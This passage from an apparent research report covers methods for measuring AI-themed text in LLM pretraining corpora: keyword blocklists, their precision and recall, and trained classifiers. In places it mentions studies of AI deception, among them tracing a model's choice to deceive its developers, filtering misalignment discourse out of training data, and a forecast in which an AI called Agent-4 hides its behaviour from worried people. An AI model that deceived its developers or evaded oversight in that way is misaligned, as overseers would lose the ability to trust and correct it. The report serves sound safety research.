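Post-training data is also overrepresented in the results. In 98 conversations that Liu analysed, it supplied 2.4% of the retrieved documents, about 45 times its share of all training documents. Almost all the rest came from pretraining data.

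Many matches are just common phrases. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, a language model judged 63% of the top-ranked documents to be relevant to the conversation. But in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself. The model invented parts of his career, and none of the documents that OLMoTrace displayed looked relevant to him. One matched only on a stock phrase about the "societal implications of technology".

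OLMoTrace's exact matching is as vulnerable to edits as a Data Portrait's. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other files also contained. Fan fiction that retells a known story with a renamed robot could cause the same problem.

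Liu and colleagues warn that a match is also not evidence that a document caused the response. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, or learned the behaviour from documents that share no wording with the response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo 2 model's answers to moral questions and found little overlap with the training data in any language. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and 1% in its decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, which may account for much of the difference. Even so, it would be hard to use exact matches to trace a model's choice to deceive its developers back to stories about deceptive AIs.

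OLMoTrace cannot measure how common such stories are either, because it retrieves at most ten documents per match and its matches depend on the prompt. But a researcher could use it to find phrases to count. They could ask an OLMo 2 model how it would react to being switched off, collect the unusual phrases that OLMoTrace highlights and count each one with infini-gram.

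## Writing a keyword list and measuring its errors

Infini-gram, WIMBD and a plain scan can all count any term, but the researcher has to choose the terms. A keyword list is a set of terms and a rule for combining them, and it flags every document that satisfies the rule. It can wrongly flag documents that use a term in another sense, and it misses relevant documents that contain none of the terms.

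### A published list of 685 terms

The fullest published keyword list for text about AI is the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used to filter their training data. They wrote it by hand in nine categories, including terms that tend to appear in discussions of misaligned AI, such as "superintelligence" and "The Terminator".

| Category | Terms | Examples | Flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot, autonomous system | With a term from the next four rows |
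| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | With an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | With an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | With an entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | With an entity |
| Science-fiction characters | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Alone |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Alone |
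| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Alone |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Alone |

Any one of the 221 terms in the last four rows is enough to flag a document. The other 464 terms work in pairs that combine one of the 128 entities with one of 336 second terms. There are 43,008 possible pairs, including "robot" with "dangerous" and "ai" with "goals".

The two terms in a pair can be anywhere in a document, so long documents often match by accident. Suppose any 1,000 words of unrelated text have a 2% chance of containing an entity and, independently, a 30% chance of containing a second term. A 1,000-word article then has a 0.6% chance of matching, while a 10,000-word article has an 18% chance, about 30 times as high. If the rule required both terms within the same 1,000 words, the long article's chance would fall to about 6%.

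Tice and colleagues describe the keyword categories that are sufficient on their own as high-precision. This is surely true of "HAL 9000", but several of their other examples have common meanings unrelated to AI, and the filter ignores capitalization.

| Term | Flags a document | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "transformer" | Alone | A device in electrical grids |
| "LLM" | Alone | Master of Laws, a university degree |
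| "Anthropic" | Alone | The anthropic principle in cosmology |
| "MIRI" | Alone | An infrared instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope |
| "agents" | With "risk" | Insurance agents, infectious agents |
| "MI" | With "risk" | Myocardial infarction (a heart attack) |

The last two rows are among the 20 most frequent triggers in the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues class them as terms related to AI safety, and "MI" presumably stands for machine intelligence. But doctors also use "MI" for a heart attack, and nearly all medical articles about heart attacks mention risk. The team reports that the flagged text covers biology and ecology as well as software, science and military affairs, as one would expect if many of the matches came from unrelated uses like this one.

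### What the 9.30% measures

Tice and colleagues designed the blocklist to remove less than 10% of the training data, and it flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. These shares depend partly on the limit, which they set in advance. With a limit of 20%, they could have added more terms and flagged more text from the same corpus.

The rules also don't match any of the usual definitions of an AI-related document. An advert for an "AI-powered toothbrush" mentions AI, but the filter wouldn't flag it if it contained no second term and none of the terms that work alone. But the team's target group included any intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. One of the flagged documents they reproduce is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course and ends with a guest saying that humans would always be at war with another equally intelligent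 species.

The biggest gap is that Tice and colleagues give no figure for precision. If the list finds nearly everything in a category, the category's true share is about 9.3% multiplied by the precision. A precision of 90% would imply a true share of 8.4%, and 20% would imply 1.9%. In a separate analysis, the team had GPT-5.1 review some flagged midtraining documents, but they don't report the share it confirmed, which would have been a rough estimate of precision. Anyone could get a better estimate by running the list on a sample of DCLM and reading 200 of the flagged documents.

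A keyword list for a different subject suggests that the precision could be low. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for biology information that could help someone make a weapon, and its pretraining data also came from DCLM. The list flagged 8.42% of documents, but only 0.94% were still flagged after a classifier checked them. Both teams preferred removing too much to removing too little, and their lists flagged similar shares of the data though the subjects have little in common.

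It is also unclear whether the midtraining figure of 7.88% is a share of documents. The filter removed only 6.8% of the midtraining tokens, so if 7.88% of documents were flagged, they were about 14% shorter than average. That would be odd, because long documents have more chances to match.

### Why the recall is optimistic

Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents to check their list. Of these, 230 belonged to the target group, and the team aimed to flag all of them. If the 230 were a random sample from the group, missing none would mean that recall was at least 98.7%, with 95% confidence.

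But the team was checking the list on the documents it had used to design it. Adding a word from each document the list misses will eventually bring recall on the test set to 100%. For example, if ten stories are about ten rogue computers with different names, a list containing those names will find all ten stories, but the names won't help it find an eleventh story about a computer with another name.

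The choice of documents makes this worse. Most came from searching DCLM for science-fiction terms, from the forum LessWrong or from a collection of AI safety literature. A keyword list that includes "Skynet" is certain to flag any document found by searching for "Skynet". Writers on LessWrong also tend to use the field's standard vocabulary. A short story on a personal blog about a house that slowly stops obeying its owner is much harder to find and much less likely to be in such a sample.

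The list still worked well enough as a filter to change the model's behaviour, though Tice and colleagues say the method is probably too crude for production training runs.

### Finding the terms

A new keyword list should start with a written definition of the category, because the definition determines which matches are mistakes. Tice and colleagues include "robot" among their entities. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026), a study of what teenagers write about AI on the Reddit forum r/teenagers, counts only posts that discuss or use contemporary AI, so a post about an ordinary robot is a false match.

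People are bad at listing relevant keywords from memory. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students, for words that would pick out tweets about Obamacare from a set of tweets about healthcare. The median person named eight words. Together they named 149, and 66% of those were each named by only one person. In a second test, on the Boston Marathon bombings, the median was seven words, and 59% were each named by only one person. No two people gave the same list.

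The participants would have recognised most of the words they left out. King and colleagues attribute these omissions to a well-documented memory effect, in which thinking of a few words from a set makes it harder to recall the others. Combining lists that several people have written separately therefore helps. Showing people candidate words from real documents also helps, because they only have to accept or reject each one.

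King and colleagues developed a method for finding candidate keywords. For text about AI, a researcher could start with documents that contain "Skynet" and train a classifier to distinguish them from a sample of other documents. Some of the documents that the classifier wrongly places in the "Skynet" group will be about similar machines with other names. Words that are unusually common in the wrongly placed documents, such as "cyborg" or "killer robots", become candidates for the list. A person chooses which ones to add and can then repeat the process with the longer list.

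A language model can also extract terms. *Deep Ignorance* used Llama 3.3 70B to extract its list from 24,453 documents on the subject. This is quick, but the list reflects the starting documents. Terms extracted from LessWrong will be good at finding essays on AI risk but may miss many children's stories about friendly robots.

Such a bias matters most when a researcher wants to know how text portrays AI. King and colleagues used each participant's list to retrieve tweets about the bombings, and found that the tweets' average sentiment depended heavily on the list. Some participants had thought of words like "terrorist" and others of words like "hero". Similarly, many rules in the blocklist of Tice and colleagues require a negative word, so bad portrayals of AI would be overrepresented among the documents it flags.

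### Testing each term

After writing the list, the researcher should draw perhaps 50 random matches for each term, read them in context and record how many belong to the category. Zhu reports precision for each keyword on a set of 297 labelled posts.

| Keyword | Posts matched | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 78 | 69 | 88% |
| "ChatGPT" | 48 | 48 | 100% |
| "AI art" | 6 | 6 | 100% |
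| "GPT" | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| "AI voice" | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Only the first two rows have enough matches to estimate a keyword's precision well. All 48 matches for "ChatGPT" were correct, which gives 95% confidence that its precision is at least 94%. The single match for "AI voice" was wrong, but its precision could still be almost anything, and 13 of the 23 keywords in the full table matched only one post. Rare terms need to be tested on more text, which is easy to find in a large indexed corpus.

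These figures also apply only to the text they come from. Zhu included "GTP" as a common misspelling of "GPT", and the one match for "GTP" was correct. In the Pile, where biomedical papers make up 14% of the text, "GTP" would usually mean guanosine triphosphate, a molecule that cells use for energy and signalling.

Terms overlap, so precision alone does not show whether a term is worth keeping. Every post that contains "AI art" also contains "AI", so removing "AI art" from a list that has both changes nothing. A better test is to examine the documents that only one term flags. Suppose "transformer" flags 1,000 documents, of which 400 are about AI, and 380 of those also contain "neural network" or another term on the list. Its precision is 40%, but dropping it would lose only 20 relevant documents and remove nearly all of the 600 false matches.

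Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, began with 795 keywords to count the prompts about cybersecurity in eight post-training datasets. After some trial runs, they stopped counting 17 of the keywords because of false matches. Some of the 17 were everyday words, such as "policy", "secure" and "sandbox". Others were abbreviations, such as "APT", which stands for a type of sustained attack but also matches the adjective "apt" when the filter ignores capitalization.

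Researchers can often narrow an ambiguous term instead. "Agent" could become "AI agent", and "LLM" could count only in documents that also contain "language model". Matching capital letters would separate most uses of the company name "Anthropic" from the anthropic principle. Weerawardhena and colleagues removed web addresses before searching, and a list that includes "ai" needs the same step because many company addresses end in ".ai".

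Another option is to require more than one match, as *Deep Ignorance* does with its threshold of two terms per document. This removes many accidental matches but can also remove a lot of relevant text when documents are short. The prompts that Weerawardhena and colleagues flagged contained about two keywords on average, so a threshold of two would have excluded many of them.

### Testing the whole list

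Zhu's two versions of the list for r/teenagers show how much a revision can change the results. A language model selected 297 posts from June 2025 that might be about AI, and human review confirmed 152 of them. The table's counts for the revised list are calculated from the published rates.

| List | Posts flagged | Correct | Relevant posts missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 33 | 33 | 119 | 100% | 21.7% |
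| Revised version | 142 | 130 | 22 | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The first list made no false matches but missed almost four-fifths of the relevant posts. After reading the missed posts, Zhu added the word "AI" on its own, the names of apps such as PolyBuzz and Copilot, and phrases for AI-generated media. The revised list found four times as many relevant posts but also made 12 false matches, nine of which contained "AI".

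Both rates for the revised list are probably too high, because Zhu tested it on the same posts that guided the revision. PolyBuzz, for instance, is on the list because it occurred in posts that the first version missed, and posts from another month might mention an app that is missing from the list. The recall figure also leaves out any relevant posts that the language model failed to select.

The sample's specificity, in contrast, is too low to apply to the whole forum. The revised list correctly ignored 91.7% of the irrelevant posts in the sample. On the whole forum, it flagged only 0.43% of the 2.16 million posts from 2023 to 2025, so its specificity there must be above 99.5%. The sample gives a lower figure because its irrelevant posts are all ones that a language model had mistaken for posts about AI, such as posts that mention bots or "Jarvis", and these are harder to classify than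 most irrelevant posts. Applying the sample's false-match rate of about 8% to the forum would give about 180,000 false matches, nearly twenty times the number of posts the list flagged.

Precision can also differ between datasets. Weerawardhena and colleagues used a classifier to check the prompts their keyword search had flagged. The share it kept roughly measures the list's precision, if the classifier was usually right.

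| Dataset | Flagged by keywords | Kept by the classifier | Share of flagged prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 0.88% | 0.20% | 23% |
| Tülu 2 | 2.46% | 1.32% | 54% |
| Tülu 3 | 1.84% | 1.39% | 76% |
| Alpaca | 0.33% | 0.32% | 98% |

The keyword search makes cybersecurity look almost three times as common in OpenOrca as in Alpaca, but after the check it is less common in OpenOrca. The order of the two Tülu datasets also reverses. Comparing corpora by keyword counts alone is therefore risky even with the same keyword list, and this would also apply to comparing the Pile with FineWeb.

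A fair test of the list uses new documents, which must be sampled at random from the corpus being studied. Choosing them by searching for terms on the list would repeat the circularity in the test by Tice and colleagues. The researcher should set the documents aside before writing the list, label them without knowing which ones it flags and use them only once. If the results lead to a change in the list, the next test needs another set.

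A random sample of flagged documents is enough to estimate precision. Estimating recall takes much more reading, because someone has to find relevant documents among those the list did not flag. Suppose 1% of the documents in a corpus are relevant and the list finds 80% of those documents. The missed documents make up 0.2% of the corpus, so a person reading unflagged documents at random would find one in about every 500. A language model could do most of this reading, but a person would still have to check a sample of the documents it rejects.

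### What a list is likely to miss

Keyword lists are weakest on fiction, because a story can describe a machine mind without calling it AI. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", from 1909, people live underground in the care of a global system that they call only the Machine. Adding "machine" to a list would flag the story, but also unrelated pages, such as those about washing machines. Other early stories use words that are now uncommon. Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", from 1899, is about a chess-playing automaton that kills its inventor, and L. Frank Baum's Oz books have a clockwork man called Tik-Tok. Terms such as "automaton" and "mechanical man" are therefore useful for Dolma, whose books are old works from Project Gutenberg, and would matter less for a collection of modern novels. Running the finished list on known stories, including some obscure ones, can reveal such gaps.

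Text in other languages is easier to handle, because the researcher can translate the list or leave that text out. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that their English keywords missed relevant prompts in other languages, so they used a language detector to exclude non-English prompts. The total used to calculate the share should then exclude them too. Weerawardhena and colleagues apparently divided by the size of the full datasets, so the share of English prompts about cybersecurity would be somewhat higher than their tables show.

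New chatbot names complicate any count over time. DCLM's data ends a month after ChatGPT's release, so a keyword list for it needs few chatbot names. The same list run on FineWeb's 2024 snapshots would miss pages that mention only Claude, Gemini or Copilot, and would therefore understate the growth in text about AI. Adding those names creates false matches, because Claude is also Monet's first name and Gemini is also a zodiac sign.

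Wording can change quickly. King and colleagues give the example of the Boston bombings, which many people followed on Twitter by searching for #BostonBombings. They lost track of the conversation when people in the city switched to #BostonStrong. Older terms can also spread to things that used to have other names. A company that advertised its "machine learning" or "smart" software in 2019 may advertise the same product as "AI" in 2024, so counts of "AI" would rise even if the subject stayed the same.

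Zhu found that the share of flagged posts rose from 0.43% in 2023–2025 to 1.08% in the first seven months of 2026. The keyword list came from posts written in June 2025, so it may miss apps that were popular in 2023, which would exaggerate the rise, and apps that appeared in 2026, which would hide some of it. Labelling a small random sample of posts from each year would show whether the list's recall had changed.

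## Detecting AI-themed text with a trained classifier

A keyword search for "machine" finds "The Machine Stops" only along with every page about washing machines, because it ignores the rest of the text. A trained classifier, which learns a category from labelled examples, can use that text. Researchers usually build one for a large corpus in six steps:

1. Write a definition of the category, with rules for borderline cases.
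2. Label a few hundred documents by hand.
3. Have a large language model label tens of thousands more.
4. Train a small, fast model to reproduce the large model's labels.
5. Test the small model on hand-labelled documents that it has never seen.
6. Run it over the corpus.

The third step is necessary because people label too slowly to produce enough training examples, and the fourth is necessary because a large model costs too much to run on billions of documents. Training a small model to imitate a large one is usually called distillation. The test needs labels from people because a test on the large model's labels would count mistakes the small model copied from it as correct.

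### The NarraDolma pipeline

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, took all six steps to measure storytelling in Dolma 1.7. They defined a narrative as a sequence of events that a narrator tells through an agent's perspective in a concrete setting, and broke this definition down into 11 features. Nine are scored from 1 to 5, such as how much conflict a passage has and how far it is told from inside a character's mind. The other two record, for a pair of events, whether one comes before the other and whether one causes the other.

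One member of the team labelled 400 three-sentence passages. Two other people checked the labels by relabelling, between them, about 120 passages for the nine scores and 275 for the events. The team used half of the 400 passages to compare three large models and the other half to test the finished classifier. They chose Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, because it was cheap and accurate enough. They had too few labelled pairs of events to split, so they used all the pairs in both the comparison and the test.

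Gemma then labelled 25,000 passages for the nine scores. Johnson and colleagues used these labels to train a copy of RoBERTa, an encoder with about 125 million parameters, which reads a text and outputs scores or categories instead of writing more text. They trained a second copy on a separate set of 25,000 passages to predict the two event features. The team named the pair NarraBERT and ran it on 13.3 million passages from 3.7 million documents to produce the NarraDolma dataset.

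For the second training set, the team favoured passages with many events, because only 35% of passages contain the two events needed to make a pair. This gave them 61,000 pairs instead of 24,000 for the same labelling cost. A project on AI would need selective sampling even more. If 1% of documents depict an AI's behaviour, 25,000 random documents would contain only about 250 training examples, and a random test set of 400 would contain about four.

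The team measured agreement on the nine scores with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The last row of the table shows means calculated from the published figures for all nine features.

| Feature | Between people | Gemma and people | NarraBERT and people |
|---|---|---|---|
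| Told through a character's perspective | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Conflict | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Change in a character's condition | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Sensory detail | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Gemma agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and distillation reduced that agreement only slightly. Each column comes from different passages, so small differences may be due to chance. The results for events were weaker. The team scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score of at most 1. On the two questions, people scored 0.89 and 0.90 against each other, while NarraBERT scored 0.77 and 0.73.

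NarraBERT's scores may also be too high. According to the paper's main text, the team trained it on Gemma's labels, but an appendix describes a final round of training on all the hand-labelled passages. If the appendix describes the released model, the model was tested on passages it had been trained on. However, the appendix may be left over from an earlier version.

### Reweighting an enriched sample

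Johnson and colleagues warn that the share of narrative text in NarraDolma does not apply to Dolma, because they deliberately included extra narrative. They scored 51 million passages with an existing narrative classifier, then took about 75% of NarraDolma from passages that scored above 0.5 and the rest from all passages regardless of score.

Enrichment also distorts the share of any category that is more common in narrative text, including depictions of AI. Suppose that 20% of Dolma's passages score above 0.5. Passages scoring that high then make up 80% of NarraDolma (the 75%, plus a fifth of the remaining 25%). Suppose also that 2% of high-scoring passages and 0.5% of the rest depict an AI.

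| Narrative score | Share of Dolma | Share of NarraDolma | Passages that depict an AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 2% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 or below | 80% | 20% | 0.5% | 4 |

In NarraDolma, 1.7% of passages would depict an AI, compared with 0.8% in Dolma. The weights in the last column correct for this difference. Each weight is a group's share of Dolma divided by its share of NarraDolma, and a researcher applies it to every passage in the group before calculating a percentage. If the researcher can identify the passages from the unfiltered 25%, it is simpler to use only those, which number about 3.3 million.

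Topic and source need weights as well as the narrative score. The team balanced the Common Crawl passages by topic, and Project Gutenberg books supply 2% of NarraDolma's passages but only about 0.2% of the tokens in Dolma 1.6. Weights can't make up for the sources the team left out entirely, including scientific papers, computer code and question-and-answer sites, which contain a great deal of technical writing about AI.

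NarraDolma also does not directly identify fiction. One of the passages that scored highest for events and conflict is a news report about an assault case at Norwich Magistrates' Court. Reddit posts about people's own lives scored high on perspective, as novels do. An encyclopedia article on HAL 9000 describes a fictional character but may have few narrative features, since Wikipedia scored low on both perspective and conflict.

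### Topic and format labels

The labels from WebOrganizer, described in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), come closer to identifying fiction. WebOrganizer gives each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is what the page is about, and the format, such as tutorial or news article, describes its style and purpose.

The team refined the categories by having Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, sort sample pages and then reading its answers. They gave the model each page's text and URL, the category descriptions in random order and five worked examples of difficult cases. A much smaller Llama model then labelled a million pages, and the 405B model labelled 80,000. The team trained encoders with 140 million parameters on the smaller model's labels, then on the 405B model's better labels, and ran them on 200 billion tokens of Common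 Crawl text.

None of the topics covers only AI. The nearest is "Science & Technology", with 4.1% of the text, but it also covers physics, biology and mathematics. Instructions for using a chatbot would probably go under "Software", a bill to regulate AI under "Politics" and a review of a Terminator film under "Entertainment". Fiction is classified by its subject, so a love story about a robot might go under "Social Life". Each page is labeled only with its most prominent topic, so the labels don't show passing mentions of AI.

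The format labels are more useful because a researcher could combine them with the results of an AI classifier to divide the matching text roughly into AI fiction, AI news and AI research. "Creative Writing" covers stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, and makes up 1.9% of the text. Academic writing, news articles and other nonfiction have their own labels. The label for personal blogs, which covers 22.9% of the text, would be less helpful because a blog can contain either a short story or an essay on AI risk.

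The format labels also don't separate film transcripts from interviews or podcasts, so HAL 9000's dialogue could end up in the same category as an interview with an AI researcher.

The encoders chose the same topic as the 405B model on 93.5% of pages and the same format on 91.8%. These figures exclude pages where the 405B model was unsure, which made up 14% of pages for topics and 21% for formats. They measure agreement with a language model rather than with people.

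Wettig and colleagues used the labels to study how two quality filters change a corpus. They found that DCLM's filter does not discard fiction, even though its examples of good text are instructions and simple explanations.

| Label | Before filtering | After DCLM's filter | After FineWeb-Edu's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| News from organisations | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
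| Entertainment | 8.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 8.4% | 15.8% |

DCLM's filter nearly triples the share of creative writing and removes most press releases. Stories about killer robots may therefore be more common in DCLM-Baseline than on the web in general, while announcements of AI products are probably rarer.

### Telling fiction from risk analysis

Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's expectations of AIs to science fiction, but essays that warn about deceptive AIs could have the same effect. Tice and colleagues treated fiction and technical safety research as the same kind of discourse and filtered out both, so their experiment cannot show which has the larger effect. Finding out would require separating the two.

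Fiction and analysis are hard to separate because no single visible feature distinguishes them. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that supplied some of the questions in the team's misalignment test, includes a passage about a system called Agent-4, which acts more cautiously to avoid proving people who worry about AI right. The passage reads like a novel, but its writers meant it as a warning about the real world. A useful set of labels would record whether a text tells a story and, separately, how the writer presents the events.

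| Document | Events presented as | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Novel about a ship's computer that mutinies | Invented | Story |
| Forecast of an AI takeover, told month by month | Possible | Story |
| Essay on why an AI might deceive its makers | Possible | Argument |
| News report of an AI that broke into a company's servers | Real | Story |
| Review of a Terminator film | Invented | Argument |

Under these labels, text in either form counts as sincere risk analysis if it treats the events as possible. A classifier that sorted text only by format would probably put the forecast with the novel.

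Both people and classifiers need context to apply such labels. Three sentences from a forecast may look exactly like three from a novel, and only the title, the website or an author's note may show the difference. Johnson and colleagues gave their annotators a short summary of each passage's source document. Leaving out the web address lowered WebOrganizer's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points for topics and 2.9 for formats. That suggests addresses would help here too, but the Pile does not record them.

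The training examples also have to keep the classifier from learning shortcuts. If all the essays come from LessWrong and all the stories from fan fiction sites, a classifier can score well by recognising each site's vocabulary, but it would then mislabel a short story on LessWrong. The filter for dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance* had a similar problem, because nearly all its expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. *Deep Ignorance* used a small Llama model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the subject in any form.

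To separate fiction from analysis, a researcher could have a model write the same AI scenario as a story and as an essay. Because the subject would be the same, the classifier would have to learn the difference in form. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents already cover each scenario in many forms, including research papers, news articles and science fiction. But they would be poor examples of sincere writing. One is a news article about an experiment at "NovaAI Safety Lab". A language model invented all of it, but nothing in the style shows that.

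Grouping documents automatically, without labels, is unlikely to work. When Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 clusters of similar text, the clusters matched their topic labels much better than their format labels (0.46 versus 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match). Clusters like these would probably put novels and essays about robots together.

### Keywords first, then a classifier

A design that needs less compute uses keywords to select candidate documents and a classifier to check them. The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, sends any document containing at least two of its 6,178 listed terms to ModernBERT-Large, an encoder that can process 8,192 tokens at once. The team trained this classifier on about 198,000 documents, including DCLM pages that the keywords had flagged and a larger Llama model had labelled.

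The share of documents still flagged after each stage differed between the two sets of training data.

| Training data | Documents | After keywords | After classifier | Matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (DCLM) | 410 million | 8.42% | 0.94% | 11% |
| Midtraining | 89 million | 9.36% | 4.96% | 53% |

The keywords flagged similar shares of the pretraining and midtraining data, but after the second stage, the midtraining data appears to contain five times as much dangerous biology as the pretraining data. That makes sense, because over a third of the midtraining documents are academic papers, many of them biomedical.

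On a labeled test set, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. More than a third of the test documents belonged to the category, far more than on the web, so the list's precision on DCLM must be much lower. The team did not measure the accuracy of either stage on the training data, and they say false positives are probably common. The classifier seems to have wrongly confirmed documents such as an article on how the Omicron variant affected oil prices, an encyclopedia entry for a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, and a question about protecting computer code from copying. A classifier for dangerous AIs could make similar mistakes with articles about computer viruses or self-driving cars.

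The final figures also shouldn't be treated as prevalence because they depend on the filter's threshold. The classifier gives each part of a document a probability, and the filter removes the whole document if any part scores above 0.0105. The team settled on this value, which removed 4.96% of the midtraining data. A higher threshold would have removed less of the same data. Long documents are also more likely to be removed because they have more parts that could cross the threshold.

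The second stage can remove false matches, but it never sees the documents that the keywords missed. The recall of the whole filter is therefore

recall of the keywords × share of correct matches that the classifier keeps

If a keyword list finds 60% of stories about AI and the classifier keeps 95% of those, the filter finds 57% of the stories. These misses matter for fiction with unnamed AIs, though they may not matter much for virology papers, which have to use technical terms. The remedy is to also run the classifier on a random sample of documents without keyword matches.

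### How far filters disagree

Classifiers meant to detect the same thing can select very different text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters that developers use, or could use, to remove harmful text from pretraining data: two word lists, three classifiers for toxic language and two quality filters. They compared the filters on sentences and documents that mention a known person, taken from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot.

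The three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of these mentions, but their results differed. Google's Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, a tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155 and a fastText classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. This overlap of about 950 sentences is a quarter of all those that either tool flagged.

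Part of the gap comes from the cutoffs, since Stranisci and Hardmeier required a score of at least 0.8 from Perspective and profanity-check. The rest probably reflects different training examples and definitions of toxicity. Without human labels, we can't tell which tool was right. But because two tools can produce similar totals from mostly different sentences, similar totals from two classifiers of AI-themed text would be weak evidence that either was correct.

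The word lists matched different terms too. The most common matches for one were sexual terms, such as "porn" and "nude", while those for the other included "slave" and the harmless phrase "married to". The choice of list also affected whose mentions were removed. The first list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A tool for finding text about AI could be similarly uneven, for example by finding most of the text about murderous robots but little of the text about helpful ones.

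### The cost of a billion documents

None of these studies compares keywords, fastText, an encoder and a large model on the same text about AI. The costs of these four methods are easier to compare, given some assumptions.

In the data for *Deep Ignorance*, 410 million web pages contained 500 billion tokens, or about 1,220 per page, so a billion such pages would contain 1.22 trillion. The keyword estimate scales up Elazar and colleagues' scan of C4, which cost about $4 and implies a price of about 4 cents per processor-hour. For fastText, the assumed speed is 200 documents per second on one processor.

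Encoders and large models run on graphics chips. A model with *P* parameters needs about 2*P* operations to read a token, so the number of chip-hours is

2 × *P* × 1.22 trillion / (operations per second × 3,600)

The assumed chip is an Nvidia H100 that costs $3 an hour and runs at about 198 trillion operations per second, a fifth of its peak speed.

| Method | Chip-hours | Cost for a billion documents |
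|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | – | $30 |
| fastText | – | $60 |
| Keywords, then an encoder on 8.42% of documents | 40 | $150 |
| Encoder with 140 million parameters | 480 | $1,400 |
| Large model with 31 billion parameters | 106,000 | $320,000 |
| Large model with 405 billion parameters | 1.4 million | $4.2 million |

These figures leave out storage, failed runs and, for the large models, the tokens in the instructions and answers. Actual costs could be much higher. The classifier stage in *Deep Ignorance* needed about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 80 H100s would finish in about 80 minutes at the assumed speed, but the team's filtering run took a day and a half. Much of that time may have been spent reading files and matching keywords, but if the encoder in the table ran as slowly, it would cost nearly $40,000.

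The cost differences between methods are large enough to hold despite such errors. Running the largest model on every document would cost almost nine times the $476,000 computing contract that covered all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*. Labelling 25,000 documents with the 31-billion-parameter model would cost about $8, which is less than an hour of a person's time costs in many countries. Human labelling is likely to be the most expensive part of building a small classifier, especially if the definition needs several revisions. Johnson and colleagues spent months refining their definition.

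A researcher who wants only one overall share may not need a small classifier, because the 31-billion-parameter model could label a random sample directly. For a category that makes up 1% of documents, a sample of 40,000 gives a sampling margin of about 10% of that share, and labeling it would cost about $13. A category that makes up 0.01% needs a sample of 4 million for the same margin, which would cost about $1,300 to label.

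The small encoder classifier is worthwhile when the researcher wants many separate estimates or the documents themselves. For example, tracking a category that makes up 0.01% of documents through all 96 snapshots of FineWeb would require a sample of 384 million documents. Labelling them would cost about $120,000 with the large model and $550 with the encoder.

### Choosing between keywords and a classifier

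The best argument for keywords is that other people can check them. Anyone can read the blocklist of Tice and colleagues, notice that "MI" also means a heart attack and count the documents that term flagged. The same list always gives the same result on the same text. A classifier's errors are harder to trace because its decision depends on millions of numbers rather than on any single word. If the model is published, as NarraBERT and WebOrganizer were, other researchers can repeat the count, but they still have to read many flagged documents to guess why it fails.

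Keywords also fit almost perfectly when the definition of an AI-related document is any document that mentions AI. A good list then mostly has to deal with synonyms and ambiguous abbreviations, and a classifier would require more resources and add a new source of error for little benefit.

The case for a classifier is much stronger when counting depictions of how an AI behaves. A keyword list can find documents that contain both "robot" and "dangerous", but it can't distinguish a dangerous robot from one that rescues people from danger. NarraBERT's results suggest that a small encoder can learn such distinctions. The model rated whether a passage takes a character's perspective about as consistently as people did, though no list of words defines that feature. Its scores also varied nearly as much within a single topic as across the whole dataset, so it was measuring more than subject matter.

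That is still only indirect evidence that a classifier would find unnamed AIs. "The Machine Stops" gradually reveals what the Machine is over about 12,000 words. NarraBERT processes at most 200 tokens at a time, and even an encoder with a window of 8,192 tokens would have to process the story in parts. The label also depends on the large model that supplies the training data. If that model does not identify clockwork men as AIs, the classifier will probably miss them too.

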